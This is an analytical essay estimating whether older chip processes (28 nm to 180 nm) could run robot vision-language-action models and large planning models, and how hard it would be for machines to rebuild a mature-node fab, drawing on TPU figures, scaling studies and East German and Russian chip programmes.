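The first TPU's memory bandwidth of 34 GB/s limits how fast it could run a robot's VLA model. A model with 3 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 3 GB, so the chip would need about 0.09 seconds to read the weights once. Running the model would take longer, because the action part has to be read again at every refinement step.

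A fuller estimate can start from π0 as Jiang and colleagues describe it. The model has 0.4 billion parameters for vision, 2 billion for language and 0.3 billion for action. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 2.7 GB and fits in the TPU's 8 GiB of memory. The action part refines 50 movements in ten steps, so the chip reads that part's 0.3 GB ten times.

| Stage | Data read | Reading time | Operations | Arithmetic time at peak |
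|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, 768 tokens | 0.4 GB | 0.012 s | 0.6 trillion | 0.007 s |
| Language, 800 tokens | 2.0 GB | 0.059 s | 3.2 trillion | 0.035 s |
| Ten action steps, 50 movements | 3.0 GB | 0.088 s | 0.3 trillion | 0.003 s |
| Total | 5.4 GB | 0.159 s | 4.1 trillion | 0.045 s |

Reading weights takes longer than arithmetic at every stage. The TPU can fetch new weights while it multiplies by the previous ones, so the whole run takes about 0.16 seconds at best, or 0.20 seconds if the two don't overlap at all.

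Real programs run slower than such estimates. A carefully written program for π0 on an RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83 percent of the speed Jiang and colleagues had calculated. The TPU often did worse in Google's data centres, where Jouppi and colleagues measured an average of 21.4 trillion operations a second across six applications, less than a quarter of the peak. At that rate the arithmetic takes 0.19 seconds, and adding the full reading time gives 0.35 seconds. This total is deliberately pessimistic because it counts some of the memory delay twice, as the chip's average was low partly because it spent much of its time waiting for memory.

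An ordinary processor also has to prepare the images. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7 that Xu and colleagues ran, this took 39 percent of a 46-millisecond run, or about 18 milliseconds. An older processor might take several times as long, although inefficient software caused part of the measured delay.

In total, the first TPU would take between 0.2 and 0.45 seconds per run. That is two to four times too slow for the standard of ten runs a second, but fast enough for the schedule on which π0's developers ran their robots.

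The first TPU predates the transformer, the type of network used in current VLA models, and would handle some of its steps badly. A new 28 nm design would need extra circuits for those steps, but they take up little space compared with the multipliers. Eight-bit weights might also be too imprecise. Xu and colleagues compared the movements that π0.5 and GR00T planned with 8-bit and 16-bit weights and found a similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means that the two plans point in exactly the same direction. They used an 8-bit floating-point format, while the TPU uses integers, so the result might be slightly worse on a TPU.

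A better 28 nm chip was also possible. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a version of the TPU with the faster memory used on graphics cards, which would have raised its bandwidth more than fivefold, to roughly 180 GB/s. They expected the change to add about 10 watts per chip and, with it, the best-case time for one run of π0 falls to about 0.06 seconds. At three-quarters of that speed, the chip would still complete 13 runs a second and meet the stricter standard.

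A 28 nm process is therefore enough for a model of π0's size. The original TPU's weak point was its memory system, which its designers could have improved without a newer process.

### The same chip on older processes

Estimating the same design at 180 nm requires rules for how chips change between processes. *Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by the VLSI Systems Center, BGU, gives the textbook rule. Each generation shrinks dimensions by 30 percent, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area, makes each one respond 30 percent faster, and cuts the energy per switch by 65 percent.

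Engineers have known for years that the rule fails for newer processes. *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017) gives equations for processes from 180 nm to 7 nm, based on simulations of a standard test circuit. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) uses curves fitted to data Intel published about its chips. Their estimates can differ widely. For a move from 130 nm to 7 nm, the older equations predict that a circuit's area shrinks by a factor of 110, and the newer tool predicts a factor of 755. For a move from 10 nm to 7 nm, the equations predict a 59 percent reduction in area and the tool predicts 37 percent, while TSMC reported 30 to 35 percent.

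Mature nodes are easier to compare. Sarangi and Baas's tool shrinks area by a factor of 8.3 between 130 nm and 45 nm, almost exactly the square of the ratio of the two node names, so the textbook rule is good enough for area in this range. By that rule, a 180 nm chip the size of the TPU would hold about one forty-first as many multipliers, or roughly 1,600. If each ran 6.4 times slower, the chip would deliver 0.35 trillion operations a second instead of 92 trillion.

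The next table applies this calculation to several processes, assuming a chip of the same area as the TPU, running at peak arithmetic speed with the same 34 GB/s of bandwidth.

| Process | Operations per second | Best time for one run of π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 92 trillion | 0.16 s |
| 40 nm | 32 trillion | 0.21 s |
| 65 nm | 7.4 trillion | 0.6 s |
| 90 nm | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 s |
| 130 nm | 0.9 trillion | 4.5 s |
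| 180 nm | 0.35 trillion | 12 s |

Going from 28 nm to 40 nm makes little difference, because memory still accounts for much of the run time. At 65 nm, arithmetic becomes the main limit, and a single chip can barely complete one run every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 180 nm, a robot that carries out 20 movements a second would finish its chunk of 50 in 2.5 seconds and then stand still for more than nine seconds. The table probably underestimates the speed of the oldest processes, since Sarangi and Baas found that speed has improved less than the textbook rule predicts. But even a 180 nm chip three times as fast would need about four seconds per run.

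SmolVLA, a smaller model, needs roughly 0.75 trillion operations per run, most of them to process its camera images. The 180 nm chip could finish a run in a little over two seconds, just before the robot ran out of planned movements. The robot would be acting on images more than two seconds old, but that might be acceptable for a slow job with nothing moving nearby.

A robot could also divide the work between several chips. It would need about 15 to 24 of the 180 nm chips to run π0 every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, if dividing the work added no overhead. The TPU is at most half the size of a large Intel server processor, so 24 chips the size of the TPU would take up at most about 8,000 square millimetres, or about a quarter of a 200 mm wafer.

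Power is harder to estimate, and the textbook scaling rule greatly overestimates the gap between older and newer chips. An operation at 180 nm would use more than 200 times as much energy as one at 28 nm under that rule. The energy a transistor uses to switch depends on its size and the square of its voltage, and the rule has voltage falling by 30 percent with each generation. Chips at 180 nm ran at about 1.8 volts, so 28 nm chips would run at 0.28 volts if the rule held. They run at about 0.9 volts because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With the real voltages, the older chip uses only about 26 times as much energy per operation.

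The TPU used about half a picojoule per operation on its most efficient application (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Multiplying by 26 gives about 12 picojoules per operation at 180 nm, or 50 joules for each run of π0. The robot's AI would use 60 to 100 watts. If the robot otherwise drew 200 watts, an extra 100 watts would cut its battery life by a third.

The chips can sit in a cabinet near the robot and receive pictures over a wireless link. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that a fast Wi-Fi connection adds only about 5 milliseconds to a run that takes half a second. A factory robot could then use two dozen old chips without carrying or powering them. This works less well in a mine or on a building site with poor coverage.

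The claim that mature nodes can run robots therefore weakens gradually as the nodes get older. One chip is enough for a model of π0's size at 28 or 40 nm, and perhaps at 65 nm, but the same job needs a cabinet of chips at 180 nm. When arithmetic is the limit, a single 28 nm chip does the work of more than 200 chips at 180 nm, so the claim should specify which nodes it covers.

### Factories that need no large model

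Some people would object that a factory doesn't need VLA models. Conveyors, machine tools and welding robots repeat the same movements, and if every part arrives in exactly the right position, they need very little vision and no language. For example, the robot maker FANUC has reportedly run a plant since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision, so the chips available in 2001 were enough to do this.

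Some outdoor work is similar. Komatsu's driverless haul trucks have carried ore in commercial mines since 2008. They follow mapped roads, use satellite positioning, and work in areas that people mostly keep out of.

But FANUC's plant, like the car plants with their welding robots, still depends on people for repairs. Repair is hard to turn into a fixed task because machines break in different ways. A pump may have a seized bearing, a cracked pipe or a bolt that someone overtightened years ago, and the robot has to find out which. A building site changes every day as the building goes up. A mine with automated trucks may still need someone to free a boulder jammed in the crusher. If nothing in the economy can do these jobs, the machines that do fixed tasks will stop one by one.

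Fixed automation would still reduce how many large models the economy needs. Suppose a plant has 1,000 fixed machines, each of which breaks down once every 1,000 hours and takes a robot two hours to repair. On average, one machine breaks down every hour and two robots are busy with repairs. With a few spares, perhaps five robots need a VLA model. Even if each robot needed 24 chips made at 180 nm, the plant would need only 120 such chips to maintain its 1,000 machines. Construction would need more robots per machine, especially in an economy that doubles every year or so.

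Repair may also need much larger models than π0. Jiang and colleagues calculated the speed of hypothetical versions with up to 81 billion parameters. By the same method, the improved 28 nm TPU would take about 0.4 seconds per run for a version with 17 billion parameters and about 1.8 seconds for the one with 81 billion, assuming it had enough memory for the weights. The 81-billion-parameter version would need at least as much memory as ten original TPUs have.

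A delay of 1.8 seconds is tolerable while a robot decides which bolt to loosen, because the pump is already switched off. The same delay would be dangerous if the robot had just lifted the motor out and it started to slip. Designers can divide the work, as Figure did with Helix, so that a small, fast network reacts to the slip while a large one plans the next step. A 28 nm chip could easily run the small network. The size needed for the large one is still unknown, because LIBERO and similar tests don't include repairs.

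## Decide where planning and design are computed

A robot's AI can run on a computer inside the robot or on one in a building that the robot reaches by radio. In an economy limited to older chips, the building has an advantage because it has room for many more of them.

### On the robot or in a building

Even with current chips, computing in the building is usually faster than computing on the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated that the VLA model π0 takes 53 milliseconds per run on a Jetson Thor inside the robot. If the model runs on a B100, an NVIDIA data-centre accelerator, the robot gets its answer in 8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 or 28 milliseconds over 5G, including transmission. On-board computing is faster when the connection is slow, as with 4G (73 milliseconds), or when the data centre is distant. Splitting the model between the robot and the accelerator rarely helps, because the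 robot then has to download the language part's intermediate results, which takes 258 milliseconds over 5G.

One server can also serve many robots. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for 64 robots on four GPUs and met the deadline for 98 percent of requests. They found that a high-end GPU over Wi-Fi 7 returned results up to three times faster than a Thor on the robot, but they held the Thor to 70 watts, about half its limit, so the gap is probably smaller at full power. They cite an estimate that on-board AI shortens a robot's battery life by up to 45 percent.

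The radio link doesn't need advanced chips. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that each run of π0 sends about 0.4 megabits of images, so a robot running it twice a second needs about 0.8 megabits a second. Wi-Fi in 2003 carried about 25 megabits a second in practice, enough for about 30 robots, and its chips were made on processes of roughly 130 to 250 nm.

Published requirements for response time differ mainly because they use different measures. *RoboECC* (2026), a paper on dividing robot models between robot and cloud, says real-time control needs more than 30 actions a second, and that unoptimised models produce three to five. But a model that plans 50 actions per run can supply 30 a second by running once every 1.7 seconds. The robot still needs its own small computer to keep its balance and to stop safely when the connection drops, and mature-node chips can handle both.

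### Binder's robots have no AI computer

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts all the AI in data centres, including the AI that steers robots and the AI that replaces engineers. His figures therefore cover planning and design as well as control.

He takes the amount of computing from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1 PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) is enough to do tasks as well as a brain does. His plausible range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. The range comes mainly from estimates of the arithmetic needed to imitate neurons and their connections in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. It assumes the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create, and enough memory and memory bandwidth.

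A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so in Binder's calculation, replacing one takes an average of 0.23 PFLOP/s. The server he assumes has eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators, delivers roughly 30 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and draws about 12 kW. It costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network. One server replaces about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 and 92 watts per worker.

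The 30 PFLOP/s figure is probably too high by a factor of two. NVIDIA rates an H100 at about 2 PFLOP/s in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, and at about 4 only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they are by zero. Most models aren't built to allow this. At the lower rating, a server replaces about 70 workers, but this correction is tiny compared with Carlsmith's range.

### The same supply from 28 nm chips

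Google's first TPU, designed, built and deployed in 15 months, shows what a 28 nm process can supply. The comparison is with Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 accelerator. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 1,260 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 17.5 PFLOP/s per GPU. According to Wccftech, each GPU has two pieces of silicon as large as a lithography machine can print, about 1,700 square millimetres in total. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives each GPU a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s and a power of 1.8 to 2.3 kW. A wiki is a weak source, but NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 of these GPUs implies similar values.

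| For each PFLOP/s (8-bit, peak) | First TPU | TPU with faster memory | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11 | 11 | 0.06 |
| Rated chip power | 820 W | 920 W | 100–130 W |
| Processor silicon | up to 3,600 mm² | slightly more | about 100 mm² |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 1.3 TB/s |

Matching one Rubin's arithmetic takes about 190 TPUs, which use up to 37 times the silicon and six to eight times the power. These ratios also hold at 16 bits, because both chips run about four times slower. Comparing Rubin's headline 4-bit rating with the TPU's 8-bit rating would make the gap look almost three times larger. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that mixing formats like this nearly doubles the measured rate of progress.

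The gap in bandwidth is much smaller. Only 43 Fury X graphics cards, also made at 28 nm, match the bandwidth of one Rubin. The difference between the arithmetic and bandwidth gaps grows on older processes. At 65 nm, it would take about 2,400 chips the size of the TPU to match Rubin's arithmetic, but only 155 graphics cards from 2008 to match its bandwidth.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, models how much this matters for real work. A 3 nm chip can do 14.5 times as much arithmetic as a 12 nm chip of the same size. If the 12 nm chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on memory transfers and 10 percent on other delays, the 3 nm chip cuts arithmetic and other delays to about 4 percent each of the original total time. Memory transfers still take 26 percent if both chips have the same memory. The 3 nm chip therefore needs about 34 percent of the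 original time, which makes it only 2.9 times as fast.

The model predicted the measured gain from one NVIDIA generation to the next fairly well for most of the programs tested, but 2.9 would be far too low for 28 nm, because in the model both chips have equally fast memory, and no 28 nm chip has had memory nearly as fast as Rubin's. A shared server can also read each weight once and use it for several robots. That saves bandwidth, so arithmetic becomes a larger share of the work, and arithmetic is where old chips do worst.

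### The cost multiplier

The older silicon would cost at most about 14 times as much as Rubin's, even though 37 times as much is needed, because older wafers are cheaper. *Defying Moore* puts a 3 nm wafer at 2.6 times the price of a 12 nm wafer, and a 28 nm wafer should cost no more than a 12 nm one. The silicon cost may be lower still if the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, as Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports, rather than halving between 12 nm and 3 nm, as *Defying Moore* reports.

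Judging by the Fury X, power costs six to eight times as much for arithmetic and five to seven times as much for bandwidth. But 190 chips also need 190 packages, plus the boards, power supplies and network links to connect and run them, and these could cost more than the silicon.

Market prices suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100, a 16 nm chip from 2016. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes a trend that would make chips 40 times as energy-efficient between 2015 and 2026. Both figures include better chip design, which a new 28 nm chip could partly copy. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says in *AI Chips* (2020) that older or general-purpose chips can cost "tens to thousands of times more"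 for the same AI work. The thousands probably come from general-purpose processors, which nobody would choose for this job.

A reasonable range for 28 nm is therefore 5 to 40 times the cost of current accelerators, with 10 to 15 times most likely. Binder's test of more expensive computing stops at ten times, so it covers only the lower part of this range. At 180 nm the multiplier would be in the hundreds or thousands, because each chip does much less computing.

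Even the 28 nm figure is modest for a single worker. Supplying 0.23 PFLOP/s takes two or three TPUs rated at about 190 watts in total. A 300 mm wafer would yield about 150 good chips, enough for 60 workers. A million workers would need 17,000 wafers, which a fab producing 40,000 a month could make in two weeks.

At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same worker would need 250 chips and 19 kW. A million such workers would need 19 GW, about the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. Uncertainty about how much computing a worker's job takes matters far more here than uncertainty about the multiplier.

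### If the thinking needs frontier AI

Nobody has software that can do all of a person's work on 1 PFLOP/s, a serious problem that counting operations leaves out. The AI that plans a machine economy might instead be a successor to today's most capable models, which developers train and run on leading-edge accelerators. If planning and design need such a model, cutting off those accelerators could stop the economy from growing even though no robot contains one.

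An operator who already has a trained model can keep it and run it slowly. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters but, like some large models, uses only a fraction of them for each token, say 50 billion. At 8 bits each, the parameters would fit in the memory of about 130 first-generation TPUs, which together draw about 10 kW. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a few layers and passes its result to the next. Reading the 50 GB of parameters needed for each token at 34 GB/s takes about 1.5 seconds. A 10,000-token plan would therefore take about four hours, although the chips could work on some 130 plans at once.

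Four hours is fine for laying out a mine but too long when a furnace is about to fail. Redesigning a pump would take 17 days if it needed a million tokens of trial and error, or about three days with the faster memory that Jouppi and colleagues modelled. Keeping a record of earlier events also takes more memory and slows the model. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a version of π0 that keeps 1,000 past camera views needs 18 GB instead of 5, and that a Jetson Thor would run it 1.3 times a second instead of 19. Slow computation is therefore adequate for much planning, and the operator can speed it up by spreading each layer over more chips.

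This reply works only for someone who has the model's weights. A customer who uses the model over the internet can lose access overnight. Binder (2026) mentions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

Another reply is that models of a given ability keep getting smaller and cheaper to run. Binder writes that AI that cost as much as human workers when it arrived would cost a fraction of that within a year. He gives no measurement to support this, and part of the past fall in cost came from better chips, which improved performance per dollar by about 50 percent a year in Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and the GB300. If software alone halved the cost each year, it would take almost four years to make up for a multiplier of 14.

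The first model that can do the planning will probably be large, even though the VLA models that control robots are small. Developers often make smaller versions by training them on a large model's answers, so shrinking a model also requires training hardware.

The last reply is that the accelerators already in use will keep working. Microsoft rented out NVIDIA's K80, a 28 nm accelerator from 2014, until 2023. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 newer H100 chips, it reported 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty GPUs or their memory. Even on the overly pessimistic assumption that every fault destroyed a chip, about 9 percent would fail each year and half would still work after seven years. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so roughly 70 percent of it is less than a year old.

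The faster the economy grows, the sooner it would outgrow its existing chips. At Carlsmith's central estimate, NVIDIA's 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins could replace about 3 million workers. An economy that started with 10,000 workers and doubled every year could rely on the site for seven years, even with 9 percent of the chips failing annually. Its operators would have that long to get 28 nm accelerators into production. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the site could replace only 30,000 workers, and the economy would outgrow it in its second year.

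### Training a model is a different job

All of the replies are about running models, and training them takes far more computing. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The first TPU couldn't train models because it was built for integer arithmetic, and training normally uses floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues note that a 16-bit floating-point multiplication can take six times the silicon and energy of an 8-bit integer one.

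The 40,000 Rubins would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 55 days if they reached 30 percent of their 8-bit rating. To match that, a 28 nm data centre would need 7.6 million chips as fast as the TPU, drawing 570 MW before cooling. It would need several times as many chips if floating-point units took up much of the silicon. The fab from the earlier example could make the 7.6 million in about six weeks. Connecting them is harder, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, and no publicly known run has used anywhere near that many. A tenth as many chips would take a year and a half to finish the same run.

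Adapting an existing model to a new task is much easier. Adamopoulos and colleagues expect robot factories to use versions of one VLA model, each trained further for a single task. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so adapting a 3-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A hundred 28 nm chips with floating-point units could probably do this in less than a day.

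The timing of a cut-off therefore matters a great deal. If it came before anyone had trained a model that could plan and repair a machine economy, the operators would have to train one on old or ageing chips. If it came later and they already had the weights, they would only need to run and adapt the model, which 28 nm chips can do.

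## Check whether machines could rebuild a mature-node fab

Machines that run AI on 28 nm chips would need a continuing supply of them, so they would have to build, supply and repair a chip plant, along with the plants that make its tools and chemicals. Doing without EUV lithography makes this easier, but most of the work would remain.

### How a fab makes a wafer

A fab repeats one short cycle of operations dozens of times. To add a layer of copper wiring to a 28 nm chip, a machine first deposits a film of insulating glass on the wafer by reacting gases in a chamber. Another machine coats the glass with a thin layer of photoresist, which changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a quartz plate carrying the pattern at four times its final size, and a lens shrinks the pattern onto the resist. Each exposure covers a rectangle roughly the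 size of a postage stamp, so a 300 mm wafer needs about a hundred exposures.

A liquid developer washes away the exposed resist. An etching machine then uses an electrically charged gas to cut trenches where the glass is bare. The fab strips off the remaining resist, fills the trenches with copper in a plating bath, and polishes the wafer until copper remains only in the trenches. Measuring tools check the thickness, the alignment with the layer below and the number of stray particles before the next layer begins. For some transistor layers, an implanter instead fires boron or phosphorus into the bare areas, and a furnace or lamp heats the wafer to repair the damaged crystal.

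Almost every step has to work almost every time. If each of 400 steps leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, 67 percent work at the end. With 1,000 steps, only 37 percent do, and raising that to 90 percent requires 99.99 percent at each step.

The next table gives rough figures for plants that produce 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. Step counts vary with what people count as a step. The 180 nm column assumes 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers in the other columns.

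| | 180 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm | 3 nm class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask layers | 20–28 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 80 or more |
| Process steps | 300–500 | 500–700 | 700–1,000 | 1,500 to several thousand |
| Finest lithography | 248 nm light | 193 nm light, dry | 193 nm light through water | EUV |
| Other tools the older process can do without | – | Copper plating | Deposition one atomic layer at a time | Etchers for fins or stacked sheets |
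| Plant cost | $1–2 billion | $3–4 billion | $5–7 billion | $20 billion or more |
| Energy per wafer | 300–450 kWh | 500–700 kWh | about 650 kWh | about 2,000 kWh |

A 180 nm fab is much easier to rebuild than a 28 nm one. It needs about half as many masks and costs perhaps a quarter as much, and every tool in it has a design that worked in 1999. But its chips do so much less arithmetic that computing with them isn't necessarily cheaper.

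### Why 28 nm needs water but no EUV

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the light and the lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Fine lines on the mask spread light at wide angles, and a lens that misses that light can't reproduce them. The factor k depends on the illumination, the mask and the resist. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25, and about 0.3 is realistic in production.

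In air, a lens's numerical aperture can't exceed 1, and the best dry lenses reach 0.93. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raises the limit because water's refractive index for 193 nm light is 1.44 times that of air. Multiplying 0.93 by 1.44 gives 1.34, close to the 1.35 of the best immersion scanners.

| Light | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
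| 248 nm, dry | 0.93 | 80 nm | 67 nm |
| 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 62 nm | 52 nm |
| 193 nm, through water | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |

The finest wiring in a typical 28 nm process repeats about every 90 nm, a half-pitch of 45 nm. Dry 193 nm lithography can't print that in one exposure, even at its theoretical limit. Immersion lithography can, with a small margin, so a 28 nm fab doesn't need EUV. The wiring of a 65 nm process has a half-pitch of about 90 nm, which dry 193 nm lithography can easily print.

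Older chip processes use simpler light sources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*, ASML's machines used 365 nm mercury lamps for processes of 350 nm and older, 248 nm lasers starting at 250 nm, and 193 nm lasers starting at 130 nm.

A fab without immersion scanners could also print 28 nm wiring by splitting each of the finest layers between two masks. Each mask would carry lines 180 nm apart, which a dry scanner prints easily. The second exposure would have to land within a few nanometres of its target, or neighbouring lines would touch. In 2007 Intel made its 45 nm processors with dry scanners, using two exposures for the transistor gates. A machine economy that could build dry 193 nm scanners but not immersion ones could certainly make 65 nm chips and would have a fair chance of making 45 nm ones. On the earlier estimates,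 one 65 nm chip can only just run a robot's VLA model.

### What remains when EUV is gone

Removing EUV takes the EUV scanner (including its vaporised-tin light source and mirrors) and the special masks and resists off the list, but everything else stays. The next table names the main suppliers for a 28 nm fab, and its counts leave out small producers.

| What the fab needs | Main suppliers | How many |
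|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | 2 |
| Scanners for 248 nm light | ASML, Nikon, Canon (Japan), SMEE (China) | 4 |
| Scanner lenses | Zeiss (Germany) for ASML; Nikon and Canon make their own | 3 |
| Scanner lasers | Cymer (US, owned by ASML), Gigaphoton (Japan) | 2 |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), AMEC, Naura (China) | 5 or more |
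| Implanters | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US), Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) | 3 or more |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Onto (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | 3 or more |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (UK), Ebara, Kashiyama (Japan), Pfeiffer (Germany) | 4 or more |
| Ultrapure wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | 5 |
| Gases | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products, Nippon Sanso | 4, plus specialists |
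| Photoresist for 193 nm light | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm, Sumitomo Chemical (Japan) | 5, plus a few smaller ones |
| High-purity natural quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, both from Spruce Pine in North Carolina | 2 |
| Blank masks | Hoya, AGC, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | 3 |
| Machines that write masks | NuFlare, JEOL (Japan), IMS (Austria), Mycronic (Sweden) | 4 |
| Programmable chips inside the tools | AMD, Altera, Lattice (US) | 3 |

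Many of these suppliers depend on equally specialised suppliers of their own. An immersion lens contains about two dozen large pieces of extremely pure glass, and its maker has to polish them to within about a nanometre of the right shape. Someone also has to make the instrument that measures the shape, which must be more accurate than the lens.

Some materials would be much harder to supply than others. The rare, naturally pure quartz from Spruce Pine lines the crucibles in which wafer makers melt ultrapure silicon. Refiners make the silicon itself chemically from ordinary quartz. Synthetic quartz also works for the crucibles but costs more, which would hardly matter to an economy with no other source. Neon, the main gas in scanner lasers, comes from the air-separation units of large steelworks, which a machine economy would have anyway.

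Photoresist would be harder. It spoils within about a year, so a stockpile doesn't last, and its makers guard their recipes closely. China has been trying to build a complete chip industry for years, but James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion lithography resists.

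The chips inside the tools seem to be the smallest problem, because the tools in the first 28 nm fabs used chips of about 32 nm or older.

Russia has published one of the few counts of what a country would have to learn to make to supply its own chip factories. www1.ru's *Russia to Equip Its Chip Factories with Hundreds of Domestic Installations* (2025) reports that the government wants to master 313 chemicals, 250 materials and 216 design programs by 2030. A humanoid robot has perhaps a few dozen kinds of parts that are hard to make, so a fab's list is at least ten times as long.

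### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany tried to build most of a chip industry in the 1980s, under Western export controls and with fewer than 17 million people. It was well placed in some ways, because Carl Zeiss Jena, the eastern half of the old Zeiss company, made lenses, lithography machines and electron-beam mask writers. In September 1988, the firm's head gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Its smallest features measured about a micrometre, more than five times the size of those made by the 180 nm process.

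The state spent roughly 14 billion marks on microelectronics in the second half of the decade, plus several billion in scarce Western currency. It still smuggled in much of the equipment, and Toshiba secretly sold it technology for the preceding 256-kilobit chip. The megabit chip never got past pilot production, and total output was in the tens of thousands, while Japanese firms were making them by the million. In 1989, the planning chief Gerhard Schürer reported that a 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks to make at home and 4 to 5 Western marks on the world market. At the exchange rate the planners used, the domestic cost was about 25 times the world price.

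East Germany could produce a working sample but not large numbers of chips at a bearable cost. The newer programmes have also mostly announced samples and prototypes, which don't show that they can produce chips in volume at a bearable cost. World prices wouldn't matter to a machine economy, but needing 25 times as much labour and material for each chip would.

### Russia's 350 nm and 130 nm machines

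Russian chip plants have long relied on foreign scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* reports that Russia could make only 12 percent of the 400 tools its chip plants used, and that smuggling raised the price of key equipment by 40 to 50 percent. The government set aside 240 billion roubles, about half the price of a 28 nm fab, for 110 development projects. It aims to replace about 70 percent of the tools and materials by 2030.

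In the autumn of 2021, the trade ministry invited bids for two lithography machines, one for 350 nm and one for 130 nm. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre (ZNTC) took on the 350 nm machine and asked for help from Planar, a Belarusian firm with experience from the Soviet period. CafeF's *Mất 4 năm và 7,5 tỷ ruble* traces the finished machine to one that Planar introduced in 2017. So ZNTC started from a working design and still took until the spring of 2025 to finish.

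www1.ru (2026) gives the machine's price as just under 392 million roubles, or roughly $5 million, and its speed as 43 wafers of 200 mm an hour, against up to 180 for an ASML machine of the 130 nm class. If it runs 80 percent of the time, it makes about 25,000 exposures a month. A 350 nm process has around 20 mask layers, so one machine supports about 1,250 finished wafers a month, and a fab producing 40,000 would need 32 of them. Each takes 18 months to build. CafeF puts the life of its laser at 10,000 hours, so a machine running around the clock would need a new laser after about 14 months.

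Reports disagree about the deliveries. In August 2026, the Russian technology site CNews wrote that ZNTC had already handed a machine to a firm in the Element group. A month later, *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026) reported, citing CNews's own sources, that the first production machine would go to a Moscow plant called Mapper in December and the next to the Element firm. Mapper handles at most 5,000 wafers a year, about a third of what one machine could print.

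The 130 nm machine is still a prototype. CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026) reports that ZNTC completed this stage on 7 August 2026, five months late, and that the ministry has allotted 5.7 billion roubles (about $70 million) to the development. Planar built much of the machine, and the firm Lassard made two prototype 193 nm lasers. ZNTC plans to sign contracts with customers in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* gives 2029 as the earliest realistic date for commercial wafers, eight years after the tender.

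Russia's existing 130 nm processes run on ASML scanners, and an expert quoted by CNews estimates that the country has 25 to 40 foreign machines of this class. Russia is further behind on other tools. In November 2025 the ministry invited bids for five kinds of equipment that Russia used to buy from the United States, Europe and Japan, including furnaces and machines for depositing aluminium. The sums listed by www1.ru (2025) total about 6.9 billion roubles, and the work is due between 2028 and 2030.

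ZNTC has also built two prototypes of an electron-beam machine that can write masks for 150 nm chips. In CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026), an industry expert says Russia still lacks photoresists for processes below 90 nm, sufficiently accurate laser interferometers, and a school of engineers with experience below 65 nm.

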